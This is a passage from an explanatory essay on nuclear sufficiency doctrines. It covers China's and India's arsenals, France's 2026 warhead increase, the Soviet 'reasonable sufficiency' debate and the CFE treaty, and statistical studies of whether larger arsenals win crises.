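China tested its first bomb in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the mainland United States. They stood in silos, used liquid fuel and probably didn't have their warheads fitted in peacetime. An attack with a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would leave two on average. China seems to have accepted so small a surviving force, presumably because no American president could be sure of destroying every missile.

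Then the United States installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. American officials say these are meant to stop North Korean missiles, but a Chinese planner with two surviving missiles would worry about them anyway. American sensors and precise non-nuclear weapons had also improved, which made the 90% figure in the calculation look optimistic for China.

In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in three fields in northern China. The US Defense Department had put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. By mid-2024 its estimate was over 600, and at the end of 2025 it still expected more than 1,000 by 2030, although it thought growth had slowed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) separately estimated that China had 320 warheads at the start of 2020 and about 600 at the start of 2025.

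China may be expanding its arsenal because it still wants a secure second strike and has concluded that the old force no longer provides one. Others think it wants to keep the United States from making nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan, which would give its conventional forces more freedom to act. It may also want the arsenal of a great power for its own sake. The silos fit the first explanation fairly well, since an attacker has to use warheads on every silo that might hold a missile. But China would have a much larger force by 2030 under any of these explanations. They differ about what happens next, because China should stop building once it can reliably retaliate if that is all it wants, but should keep going if it wants to equal the United States.

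India officially set out its doctrine of "credible minimum deterrence" in 2003. The doctrine promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage. The government has never published the number of weapons this requires, and Jaswant Singh, then foreign minister, said in 1999 that the minimum wasn't fixed and would change with India's security environment. That makes it hard to say how large an arsenal would breach the doctrine.

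What India has done tells us more. By SIPRI's estimates it went from 150 warheads to about 180 between 2020 and 2025, while China nearly doubled its arsenal. China had about twice as many warheads as India at the start of that period and more than three times as many at the end. India meanwhile put a second missile submarine into service and tested a missile that can carry several warheads. This looks like a state that cares about whether its weapons will survive and get through, and is willing to fall further behind in numbers. (A shortage of plutonium or slow factories could produce the same pattern, so it isn't proof.)

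### France changes its number

France put sufficiency into its official doctrine more explicitly than any other nuclear power, and in March 2026 it raised the number.

France's arsenal reached over 540 warheads during the Cold War according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, or about 500 according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). France then gave up its land-based missiles and closed the plants that made plutonium and uranium for bombs. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300 warheads under the name *stricte suffisance* (strict sufficiency), which held for 18 years. France now has about 290 warheads, which it can deliver from Rafale aircraft and from four submarines, at least one of which is always at sea.

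On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron spoke at Île Longue, the submarine base in Brittany, and ordered the first increase in France's warheads since 1992. Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, gave four reasons: rivals' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility of adversaries acting together, and the risk of proliferation. He didn't say how many warheads he wanted, and he announced that France would no longer publish the total. He also said that France didn't need to match anyone else's arsenal and wouldn't enter an arms race.

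Some critics took this as the end of strict sufficiency. Pressenza, a news agency, listed the concept among the things France had abandoned, along with openness about the arsenal, and called the changes "a serious step backward". Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, observes that Macron dropped the term "strict sufficiency" and spoke instead of thresholds strictly consistent with the deterrent's operational effectiveness, though she thinks the spirit is similar.

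On the other reading, France made the same calculation under new conditions. CSIS argues that strict sufficiency "has never been a static concept", because France sized its arsenal to do a certain amount of damage and needs more warheads to do it when defences improve. Emmanuelle Maitre, a researcher who gave evidence to French deputies, also thought the principle was unchanged (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) treats the whole speech as a clarification of ideas that go back to Charles de Gaulle.

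The official texts support the second reading. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* rejects any logic of parity but describes the size of the arsenal as changeable by nature, since it has to take account of threats and defences. In the ministry's *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, went further and said that France doesn't size its arsenal by reference to other countries' nuclear or conventional capabilities. That can't be literally true, because the missile defences France has to take account of are capabilities of other countries. She presumably meant that France doesn't try to match other countries' warhead numbers.

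But defences may not explain the increase. In the same speech Macron said that France's newest submarine warhead was optimised to penetrate all defences, and Fayet notes that Macron didn't question whether French weapons could get through. If they can, *q* is close to one, and France doesn't need more warheads to overcome defences, at least for now. The ministry says it is anticipating future defences, which is reasonable when a warhead takes years to build, but outsiders can't check this claim.

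The increase may be due more to *D*. France has more to aim at if it might face Russia and another power at once. Macron also replaced the old standard of "unacceptable damage" with damage from which no state, however vast, would recover, and he left out the usual statement that France targets an adversary's centres of power. Fayet thinks this could mean a longer list of targets, but Maitre thinks the new wording doesn't change the substance.

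Allies may be another reason. In the speech, Macron offered European partners a part in French nuclear exercises and temporary deployments of French aircraft. CSIS suggests that 290 warheads might have been enough to deter an attack, but that allies used to American ideas about deterrence needed to see a larger arsenal. French officials have always denied any link between the size of the arsenal and the protection of Europe.

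The new warheads won't make the force harder to destroy. Fayet reports that France has announced no extra submarines or aircraft, so the warheads must go on existing submarine missiles or on additional air-launched ones. If an enemy found and sank the submarine on patrol, any extra warheads aboard would be lost too. France would counter that kind of threat by spreading its aircraft across allied territory in a crisis, in what Macron called an archipelago of forces.

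France still follows sufficiency in rejecting parity, but it no longer tells other states the limit on its arsenal. A published ceiling of 300 warheads let a rival see that France wasn't building a force for a first strike. Now that the number is secret and adjustable, a rival has to rely on Macron's assurance and can't distinguish a careful recalculation from the start of an arms race.

### What makes the number move

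None of these governments found a force that stayed sufficient whatever its rivals did, but a rival's defences changed what was sufficient much more than its stockpile alone did. Between 1968, when Britain's first Polaris submarine went on patrol, and 1986, the Soviet stockpile grew from under 10,000 warheads to about 40,000, and Britain kept its 64 missiles throughout. However, Britain spent a billion pounds on getting past the 64 interceptors that the Soviets put around Moscow. In the terms of the first section, *F(s)* was nearly flat as the Soviet Union added warheads and rose when it added interceptors.

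Britain is imperfect evidence because it was also under American protection, so misjudging the force it needed would have been less dangerous. China had no such protection after it broke with the Soviet Union, yet it also kept a tiny force for decades while the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. Its build-up came after the United States had improved its defences and its ability to find and hit missiles, as the formula would predict, but the timing also fits China's growing wealth and ambition.

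The end of New START will test this further. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no other agreement limits American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The previous September, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump didn't formally accept the offer and called for a new and better treaty. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Each side can now add warheads to its existing missiles without breaking any agreement, and neither has a right to inspect the other.

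A few hundred more American or Russian warheads would make little difference to a French or British submarine at sea, but they would put China's silos at greater risk. Aiming two warheads at each of the 300 new silos would take 600, more than a third of what New START allowed the United States to deploy. American planners who want to target those silos and still deter Russia therefore have a reason to ask for more warheads, as the Air Force did in 1960. China would then have a reason to dig more silos.

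## What was the Soviet doctrine of reasonable sufficiency, and what became of it?

A weaker nuclear state can hide the weapons it relies on in submarines, but land armies are harder to fit into a doctrine of sufficiency because the tanks that drive out an invader can also invade. For most of the Cold War, Soviet generals planned to defend their country by attacking. In the late 1980s, the Soviet leadership tried to define an army that could protect the country but was visibly unable to conquer another.

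The old plans alarmed NATO, and with good reason. Kipp (1990), in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, describes lectures at the Soviet General Staff's academy in the mid-1970s that taught officers to begin an offensive in Europe with surprise air strikes on enemy airfields, targeting nuclear-armed aircraft first.

These plans were dangerous for the Soviet Union too. NATO was ready to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war, so a Soviet offensive had to destroy most of those weapons before NATO could fire them. As Legro explained in *Soviet crisis decision-making and the Gorbachev reforms* (1989), NATO therefore had a reason to disperse its nuclear weapons early in a crisis, and the Soviet Union had a reason to strike before NATO dispersed them.

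### From the party congress to the Warsaw Pact

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. According to Clark and Laird's *Soviet Military Thinking and Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1990), he first spoke of reasonable sufficiency that October, on a visit to France. In February 1986 he told the 27th Congress of the Soviet Communist Party that no country could now protect itself by military and technical means alone, and that security required "the lowest possible level of strategic parity". So the doctrine at first still included parity, with fewer weapons on each side. Gorbachev left open whether the Soviet Union could be safe with less than the United States had.

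On 29 May 1987 the leaders of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact declared that their military doctrine was strictly defensive and that its purpose was to prevent war. Soviet leaders had always called their doctrine defensive, but they had meant only that they wouldn't start a war. Clark and Laird quote a Polish commentator who admitted that the war plans had treated attack as the main way to repel aggression. The leaders now claimed that those plans would be defensive too.

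In a letter to the West German researcher Albrecht von Müller, Gorbachev set two separate tests, one for the size of a state's forces and one for whether their structure would let them launch an offensive. A small army of tanks and paratroopers could pass the size test and still be able to launch an offensive, while a huge army of men in concrete bunkers could fail the size test but be unable to launch one.

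### Enough compared with what?

Soviet officers and civilian analysts soon disagreed about what the doctrine meant. General Dmitry Yazov, whom Gorbachev had made defence minister ahead of 50 more senior officers (Cox, *Soviet and New Thinking*, 1990), wrote that conventional forces were sufficient if they could reliably defend the socialist countries, but that American and NATO actions set the limits of sufficiency. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, promised that the Soviet Union would always be able to match any steps the West took. If they were right, *F(s)* rises with *s*, and reasonable sufficiency amounts to parity.

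Several civilian analysts in Moscow's research institutes wanted to break this link. Vitaly Zhurkin, Sergei Karaganov and Andrei Kortunov argued in December 1987 that a fraction of the Soviet nuclear arsenal could inflict unacceptable damage, so the country could safely agree to large cuts. Aleksei Arbatov thought it senseless to chase a "symbolic parity" if the other side irrationally kept building. In 1989 he published a plan to cut personnel and weapons purchases, which he thought could save 40 to 50% of the defence budget.

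The officers had a point about land forces. The size of the army the Soviet Union needed did depend on the size of NATO's, since a force designed to stop one NATO army might not have stopped another twice as large. The point is much weaker for nuclear retaliation because, as Jervis argued, more American warheads don't protect American cities. Yet the officers insisted on equality most firmly in nuclear weapons. General Alexei Lizichev said in 1989 that the Soviet Union would keep its conventional forces at the minimum needed for defence and its strategic nuclear forces equal to America's.

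The officers reasoned that the United States had used nuclear blackmail before and would do so again if it got ahead. Damage curves can't refute this claim because it is about how leaders behave in crises.

The generals were also defending their position as the only people in the country who knew the military facts. According to Legro, Soviet officers at the arms talks with the United States around 1970 reportedly objected to discussing military matters in front of their own civilian officials. Researchers at the Moscow institutes had to get military information from Western publications. So when Gorbachev invited civilians to say how much was enough, he also took away the General Staff's power to answer that question alone.

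### Three schools on nuclear weapons

Clark and Laird sort the Soviet debate on nuclear weapons into three schools. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the commander of the Warsaw Pact's forces, spoke for the most conservative school, which wanted to preserve parity with the West and lower its level only by treaty. This school acknowledged that the arms race had become dangerous but opposed any further one-sided cuts.

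The reasonable sufficiency school thought that the size of the arsenal should depend on the political and military situation, and that the Soviet Union no longer needed as many weapons as the United States. Arbatov estimated that 400 megaton-class warheads could destroy up to 70% of American industry. He called any weapons beyond those needed to deliver that blow after an attack "evidently unnecessary". McNamara had used the same number for the American warheads needed against the Soviet Union.

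A few civilians went further and argued for minimum deterrence. In June 1989 Radomir Bogdanov and Andrei Kortunov proposed that the Soviet Union cut its arsenal to 500 warheads, on mobile missiles and submarines, whatever the United States did. They believed that as few as five large warheads exploding over the East or West Coast would be unacceptable to any American government.

Their proposed force could withstand a very successful attack. Suppose that the 500 warheads are on separate launchers, and that an American first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Five would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be under 1%. This calculation holds somewhat less well for the submarines, because an enemy that sinks one destroys dozens of warheads together.

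Colonel Vladimir Dvorkin and a colleague replied two weeks later in the same newspaper that such a small force couldn't protect the country from nuclear blackmail. Igor Malashenko, another civilian analyst, thought militarily useless weapons mattered politically only if leaders believed they did. He may have been right, but a Soviet leader couldn't control what American presidents believed.

The first school largely won. *Soviet Military Strategy Towards 2010* (McConnell, 1989) concluded that nuclear sufficiency still meant parity, and that the Soviet armed forces were becoming more interested in counterforce. It relied heavily on a 1988 book by three military theorists, who listed "repelling an opponent's aerospace attack" as the first task of the armed forces. For the navy, this meant tracking enemy missile submarines in peacetime and attacking them at the start of a war to reduce the damage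 from retaliation, which a state content with a second strike would not need to do.

The book was the work of theorists, not a war plan, and Soviet civilians told Westerners privately that it wasn't very significant. But even Arbatov wrote that the country should maintain the strategic balance "whatever the cost". The START treaty, signed in July 1991, limited each superpower to 1,600 missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The Soviet Union never tried relying on a nuclear arsenal much smaller than America's.

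### Getting past missile defence without copying it

The civilians had more success on missile defence. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that aimed to stop Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. A committee of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued for an "asymmetric response", meaning cheaper ways to defeat the defences, rather than a matching system. Engineers could add decoys, design rockets that burned out sooner so the defence had less time to hit them, or build simple weapons to destroy the American satellites.

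This argument applied sufficiency to technology. If the Soviet Union only had to be able to retaliate, it could do without its own shield as long as it had a way to keep *q*, the share of its warheads that would get through, from falling too far. The argument also made diplomacy easier. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one that December.

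The United States never deployed the space-based system, so nobody learned whether the Soviet response would have worked or what it would have cost. The Soviet Union also did not rely completely on that response. In May 1987, the month of the Warsaw Pact's declaration, it launched a prototype platform for a space laser, but the platform failed to reach orbit.

### An army that can't invade

For conventional forces, the Soviet civilians borrowed from West European research on defensive defence, the idea of an army that can hold territory but can't seize it. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed in 1976 that his country replace most of its tank divisions with small teams of infantry, each defending its own patch of countryside with anti-tank missiles. An invader would meet resistance everywhere but find no large formations worth a nuclear strike. The teams would rely on local hiding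 places and supplies, so they would be of little use for invading East Germany.

Afheldt's critics doubted that scattered infantry could stop an attacker who concentrated his tanks on one road, or retake lost ground. Lutz Unterseher and his colleagues suggested a mixture, which they compared to a spider and its web. Light infantry would form the web, and a smaller number of tanks would move within it, relying on it for supplies and information. The tanks would be much less dangerous outside the web.

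The Danish researcher Anders Boserup stated the aim more generally. Let *D* be what a side's forces can do in defence and *O* what they can do in attack. Two rivals, A and B, are both secure if

*D*(A) > *O*(B) and *D*(B) > *O*(A)

Parity doesn't guarantee this, because two identical armies built for rapid attack may each be able to overrun the other, which gives each a reason to move first. The condition doesn't require parity either, since the smaller army only has to defend better than the larger one can attack. But the *D*(B) that B needs depends on *O*(A), so B has a floor only if A can't keep raising its offensive strength, or if B can cancel each increase cheaply.

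Soviet analysts met Boserup, von Müller and others through Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with arms control. Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of Moscow's Institute for the USA and Canada, then worked on the Soviet version with Valentin Larionov, a retired general who had helped to write the best-known Soviet book on nuclear strategy. In 1988 they described four ways in which an alliance might defend itself. McConnell sets them out in detail:

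1. **Immediate counter-offensive.** The defender answers an attack by attacking at once and tries to move the war onto enemy soil. McConnell notes that this was Soviet strategy in the 1930s and again from 1945 until 1987.
2. **Defence, then invasion.** The defender absorbs the attack, giving up ground if necessary, and then advances until it has defeated the enemy on his own territory. The model is the Battle of Kursk in 1943, when the Soviet command chose to let the Germans attack first, wore them down and then began an advance that ended in Germany.
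3. **Defence, then restoration.** The defender drives the invader out and stops at the border. The model is the Battle of Khalkhin Gol in 1939, when Soviet troops defeated a Japanese force in Mongolia without pursuing it into Japanese-held Manchuria.
4. **Forces unable to attack.** Neither side has the means for a large offensive. Its troops can win local battles and make small counter-attacks, but they can't win a campaign.

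The Warsaw Pact's 1987 declaration ruled out the first model but didn't choose between the second and third. Kokoshin and Larionov had favoured the Kursk model that summer. By September 1988 Kokoshin was calling this view out of date, and in March 1989 he told a committee of the US Congress that the aim should be to restore the original border without crossing it.

Khalkhin Gol is an awkward model for a defensive army. Bellamy and Lahnstein (1990) point out in *The New Soviet Defensive Policy* that the two sides disagreed about where the border ran, so the Soviet Union was settling a dispute by force as well as repelling an invader. General Georgy Zhukov assembled about 65,000 men against 28,000. He had his troops bring up timber and hand out leaflets about defensive preparations to make the Japanese think he was digging in. Then he surrounded the Japanese force and destroyed most of it.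 The Soviet aims were arguably defensive, but Bellamy and Lahnstein saw "nothing defensive about the conduct of the battle itself".

An army that can do what Zhukov did can probably also cross a border, and only its government's orders stop it. A nervous neighbour can't rely on those orders, so the third model can reassure him only if the defender also gives up the equipment needed to keep advancing, such as large fuel stocks and river-crossing bridges. McConnell found that supporters of the third model generally wanted such changes in the forces, and wanted the Soviet Union to start making them unilaterally.

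The fourth model would be more reassuring, but Kokoshin and Larionov said little about how to build such an army in practice. They also did not account for reserves. Yazov and other senior officers wanted to keep conscription, which would give even a small standing army millions of trained men to call up. McConnell feared that Europe might then replace competition between standing armies with a race to mobilise, as in 1914.

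### The cuts of December 1988

In June 1988 Georgy Arbatov, Aleksei's father and the head of Kokoshin's institute, sent Gorbachev a memo that discussed cutting Soviet forces by 500,000. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, the Soviets still expected the West to make cuts too. On 7 December Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would make cuts even if the West did not. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988) gives the figures, and a commentary in the same newspaper, *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*, gives the percentages.

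| | Announced cut | Share of Soviet total | Part coming from Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 500,000 | about 10% | 50,000 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 18% | 5,000 |
| Artillery | 8,500 | 27% | not specified |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | 18% | not specified |

These cuts reduced the Soviet lead without ending it, which took less faith in sufficiency than accepting a deficit would have. The British government told Parliament a week later that the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and artillery would fall from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988). The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put the remaining lead in tanks at 2 to 1.

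The cuts in Eastern Europe fell most heavily on forces suited to attack. Gorbachev promised to withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to remove the units trained for air assault and river crossings. Assault bridges are essential for an advance to the Rhine but of little use for holding ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* counted 14 Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe, so the plan removed over 40% of them but only a tenth of the troops. In his *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), Gorbachev also promised to take many of the tanks out of the remaining divisions, which would make their structure "unambiguously defensive".

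McConnell credits civilian analysts with the idea of acting alone and says the high command was solidly against it. On the day of the speech, it became public that Akhromeyev was retiring as chief of the General Staff, officially for health reasons. CIA estimates published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the speech surprised American officials and that the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush was reluctant even to compromise with Gorbachev.

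The withdrawals began in 1989. That autumn the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and Gorbachev didn't use his troops to save them. The new governments in Prague and Budapest wanted all Soviet forces out, and the last ones left both countries by the middle of 1991, so the defensive divisions Gorbachev had promised existed only briefly.

### Equal ceilings and a "sufficiency rule"

The doctrine's main lasting result was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed on 19 November 1990. It set limits on five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

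| | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The limits in the right-hand column, known as the sufficiency rule, stopped any country from holding more than roughly a third of all the weapons allowed in the area. NATO had proposed the rule with the Soviet Union in mind, since no other country came close to the limit. The treaty therefore applied the language of sufficiency to a cap on one country's share, without anyone working out what a country needed to repel an attack.

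The negotiators had practical reasons for this, since inspectors can count tanks but can't certify that a division is defensive. Equal ceilings also sounded fair, and any other ratio would have led to long arguments about geography and the quality of weapons. For a similar treaty based on floors, negotiators would have had to decide how much force each country needed, and Soviet officers and civilians couldn't agree on that even among themselves.

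The Soviet Union did end up with less than parity, though not by design. By the time of the signing the Warsaw Pact was close to collapse, and it dissolved in July 1991. That left the Soviet Union with only its own share of the Pact's allowance, 13,150 tanks, against NATO's 20,000. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors divided that share, and Russia received 6,400 tanks, less than a third of NATO's limit. Russia accepted the figure in 1992, and no state invaded it. But it still had thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, so this shows at most that a state can do without parity in tanks when it has parity in nuclear weapons.

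The Soviet army plainly hadn't accepted the civilians' reasoning. Before the signing it moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. It then reassigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed they didn't count. Western governments refused to ratify the treaty until Moscow gave way on the reassigned divisions and promised to destroy some of the equipment beyond the Urals. Moscow did both in June 1991.

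### Why did Moscow pull back?

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its military spending. Its growth had been slowing since the mid-1970s. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that officials had told him the military took 16% of the state budget, but that the true figure was 40%. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that relative decline mattered most. The Soviet Union was competing with a much richer group of countries and falling further behind them. Even many conservatives in Moscow had accepted that it needed to cut its commitments.

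McConnell thought at the time that the doctrine's ultimate motive was military. He suspected that SDI had convinced Soviet leaders that they would lose a future contest in space unless they first caught up in computing, and that they were giving up tanks to pay for it. He admitted that his evidence was circumstantial, but Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze did say that the ability to create new weapons now mattered more than stockpiles. The Soviet Union had also cut its forces to help the economy in the 1920s, the late 1940s and the 1950s, then built them up again. If McConnell was right, reasonable sufficiency was another temporary pause, but the Soviet Union collapsed before this could be tested.

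Soviet decline helps explain why Moscow wanted to spend less, but it is a weaker explanation of what Moscow chose to give up. A poor state can cut its forces and still keep the ones best suited to attack, or keep its tanks until the other side makes concessions in return for their removal, as the General Staff wanted. Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* traces the particular choices to contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, who had worked out the arguments for restraint years before Gorbachev needed them. The role of Kokoshin and his colleagues fits this account well. Soviet leaders had also learned from experience that more weapons could make them less safe. As Cox recounts, the Soviet military deployed new SS-20 missiles in Europe in the 1970s, and the United States responded with Pershing II and cruise missiles aimed at the Soviet Union.

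Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry asked in 1991 why decline hadn't made the Soviet Union more aggressive. Leaders who fear that their country is declining have sometimes chosen war while they still had a chance of winning, as Austria-Hungary's did in 1914. Deudney and Ikenberry answered in part that nuclear weapons had made retreat safe. The Soviet Union could give up its buffer of allied states in Eastern Europe because no army would march on Moscow through Poland if that meant nuclear war.

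This explanation is plausible and matters most for the idea of a floor, but the record doesn't fit it neatly. Leonid Brezhnev had a secure nuclear force by the early 1970s and went on building tanks and missiles for another decade, so a floor may allow a government to stop competing without making it want to. There is also evidence that Gorbachev was relying on his rivals' intentions and didn't think he needed a floor. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became his foreign policy aide, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev saw no real risk in ending the arms race, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely.

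The warheads probably still mattered to the people around Gorbachev. A marshal who didn't trust NATO could tell himself that the country would survive even if Gorbachev was wrong. The Soviet army probably would not have left East Germany as quietly if it had thought only the border protected Moscow from NATO.

### What the doctrine never faced

No enemy attacked the Soviet Union between 1986 and 1991, and there is no sign that any government planned to, so the period can't show whether the reduced army would have repelled an invasion. Nor did NATO seriously test whether it could force a weaker Soviet Union to give way on something vital. The nearest case is German unification in 1990, when Gorbachev let a united Germany stay in NATO. He could have held out for much longer, because he had several hundred thousand troops in East Germany and a legal right to a say. But he badly needed West German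 loans, and his military forces could not help him get them.

The Soviet Union's own citizens and officials brought it down while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which could deter an invader but could not stop the republics from leaving. In August 1991 Yazov, who had done much to define sufficiency for the army, joined a coup against Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, and the republics hurried to leave the union. In December, 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and by the end of that month the Soviet Union no longer existed.

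Russia inherited a much weaker army and soon relied more on its nuclear weapons. In November 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise not to use them first. NATO had likewise relied on nuclear weapons in the 1960s to make up for its weakness in tanks. In its new doctrine, Russia acknowledged that conventional forces short of parity had been sufficient only because nuclear weapons backed them.

The conventional forces treaty lasted longer than the doctrine. States destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under it, and inspectors checked the results. But its balance between two alliances made less sense as former members of the Warsaw Pact joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed a revised version with a separate limit for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December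 2007.

In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's army was smaller and poorer than NATO's combined forces, but Ukraine's was weaker than Russia's. A limit that keeps a state from overrunning its strongest rival may not protect its weaker neighbours, so whether an army counts as defensive depends on how strong those neighbours are. Russia formally left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members suspended it in response.

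## Did weaker nuclear states hold their own against stronger ones?

No enemy tested Gorbachev's reduced army, but nuclear states have confronted each other many times, usually with unequal arsenals. Political scientists have tried to work out which side did better. If a nuclear floor exists, the stronger side shouldn't be able to make the weaker one give way on vital matters, even with extra warheads, though the weaker side won't necessarily win such confrontations.

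### Does the larger arsenal win?

The American political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks the state with the larger nuclear arsenal usually has the advantage in a crisis. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied 20 crises between nuclear states from 1946 to 2001. Some crises had more than two participants, so there were 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair once from each side to get 52 observations. He estimated how a larger arsenal affected a state's chance of winning, allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and whether the state had an assured second strike. States with the larger arsenal won significantly more often. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that they were over ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

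Kroenig agrees with Schelling and Jervis that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, but he disagrees with Jervis about which states can bear more risk. He argues that a state with more weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will take greater risks in a crisis. If he is right, *F(s)* doesn't level off, because each addition to the leader's arsenal makes it willing to risk slightly more.

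Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), three Harvard researchers, reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* and got a much weaker result. They began with the double entries, one for each side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union has lost by definition, so the second entry adds very little information. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but an error in his data spoiled the correction. The researchers fixed the error and adjusted for the small number of crises. The probability of seeing so strong a link if arsenal size made no difference then rose from 0.3% to 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff.

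They also disputed several of his historical judgements. He had included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, although it had only tested a bomb and had no arsenal, and he had counted the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis as a Soviet victory based on Henry Kissinger's memoirs. If you think there is even a 5% chance that their corrections are right, the effect is no longer statistically significant, even by a looser 10% standard.

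Correcting the entries wouldn't solve the biggest problem, which is that the state with the larger arsenal was nearly always the stronger one in conventional forces too. Only two observations broke this pattern. Kroenig's model controls for conventional strength, but with so few exceptions, its predictions for a state with a large arsenal and a weak army have to be extrapolated from other cases.

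An assured second strike predicted victory much more reliably than arsenal size did. It was significant at the 5% level in all but two versions of the model that Higgins and colleagues compared, while arsenal size was significant in none. You'd expect this if there is a floor, since a secure force would matter a great deal and further warheads very little. But the finding comes from the same 20 crises, and Higgins and colleagues urged "extreme caution" about drawing any conclusions from so few.

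Kroenig also grouped compromise and stalemate with defeat, which makes his measure a poor test of whether a floor exists. A state that only wants to be left alone can live with a stalemate, and a stalemate against a far stronger rival is roughly what minimum deterrence is meant to achieve. When Higgins and colleagues put compromise and stalemate in a separate category and used the outcomes from the original crisis database, the advantage of the larger arsenal was again not significant.

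### When nuclear states make demands

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's paper, seems to contradict his conclusion. They studied compellence, which means using threats to make another state change what it is doing, whereas deterrence tries to stop it from starting something. Among more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states.

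Their explanation is that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons don't help with either. A government can't occupy a disputed valley with a missile, and destroying a city to get the valley would do that government enormous harm, even if the victim had no nuclear weapons.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different cases. Kroenig included only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Most of the threats in the other study came from states without them, and many of the targets had none either. A nuclear state might find it very hard to coerce a non-nuclear one with a threat nobody believes, while the size of its arsenal could still matter in a crisis with a nuclear rival, where events could escalate beyond either side's control.

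They also measured success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether the target gave in to a demand, while Kroenig asked whether a state came out of the crisis with what it wanted, which could mean keeping what it already had. He counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory because China didn't invade Taiwan, but Higgins and colleagues point out that China may not have intended to. It had sent forces to the coast to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence, and Taiwan didn't declare it.

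With only 20 crises, choices like these can determine the answer. Higgins and colleagues found that uncertainty about two outcomes, Korea in 1950 and the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, was enough to make Kroenig's result insignificant at the 10% level. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such sensitivity is unsurprising because nuclear crises follow different logics. If that is right, a weaker state can't learn much about its own crisis from an average over all of them.

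Both studies have a problem that Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, call strategic selection. A state that expects to lose may give way before there is a crisis to record, and a state that knows its threat will fail may not make it. The recorded cases are therefore the ones in which both sides thought they had a chance, where an advantage in weapons is hardest to see. A state without a floor of power might concede year after year without ever losing a crisis, and no dataset of crises or threats would show it.

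### Do nuclear weapons keep attackers away?

A state that has a floor should also be attacked less often. A 2009 study suggested that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, traced this figure to a computational error. Using better methods and data from 1945 to 2000, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, nor significantly more or less likely to have small clashes.

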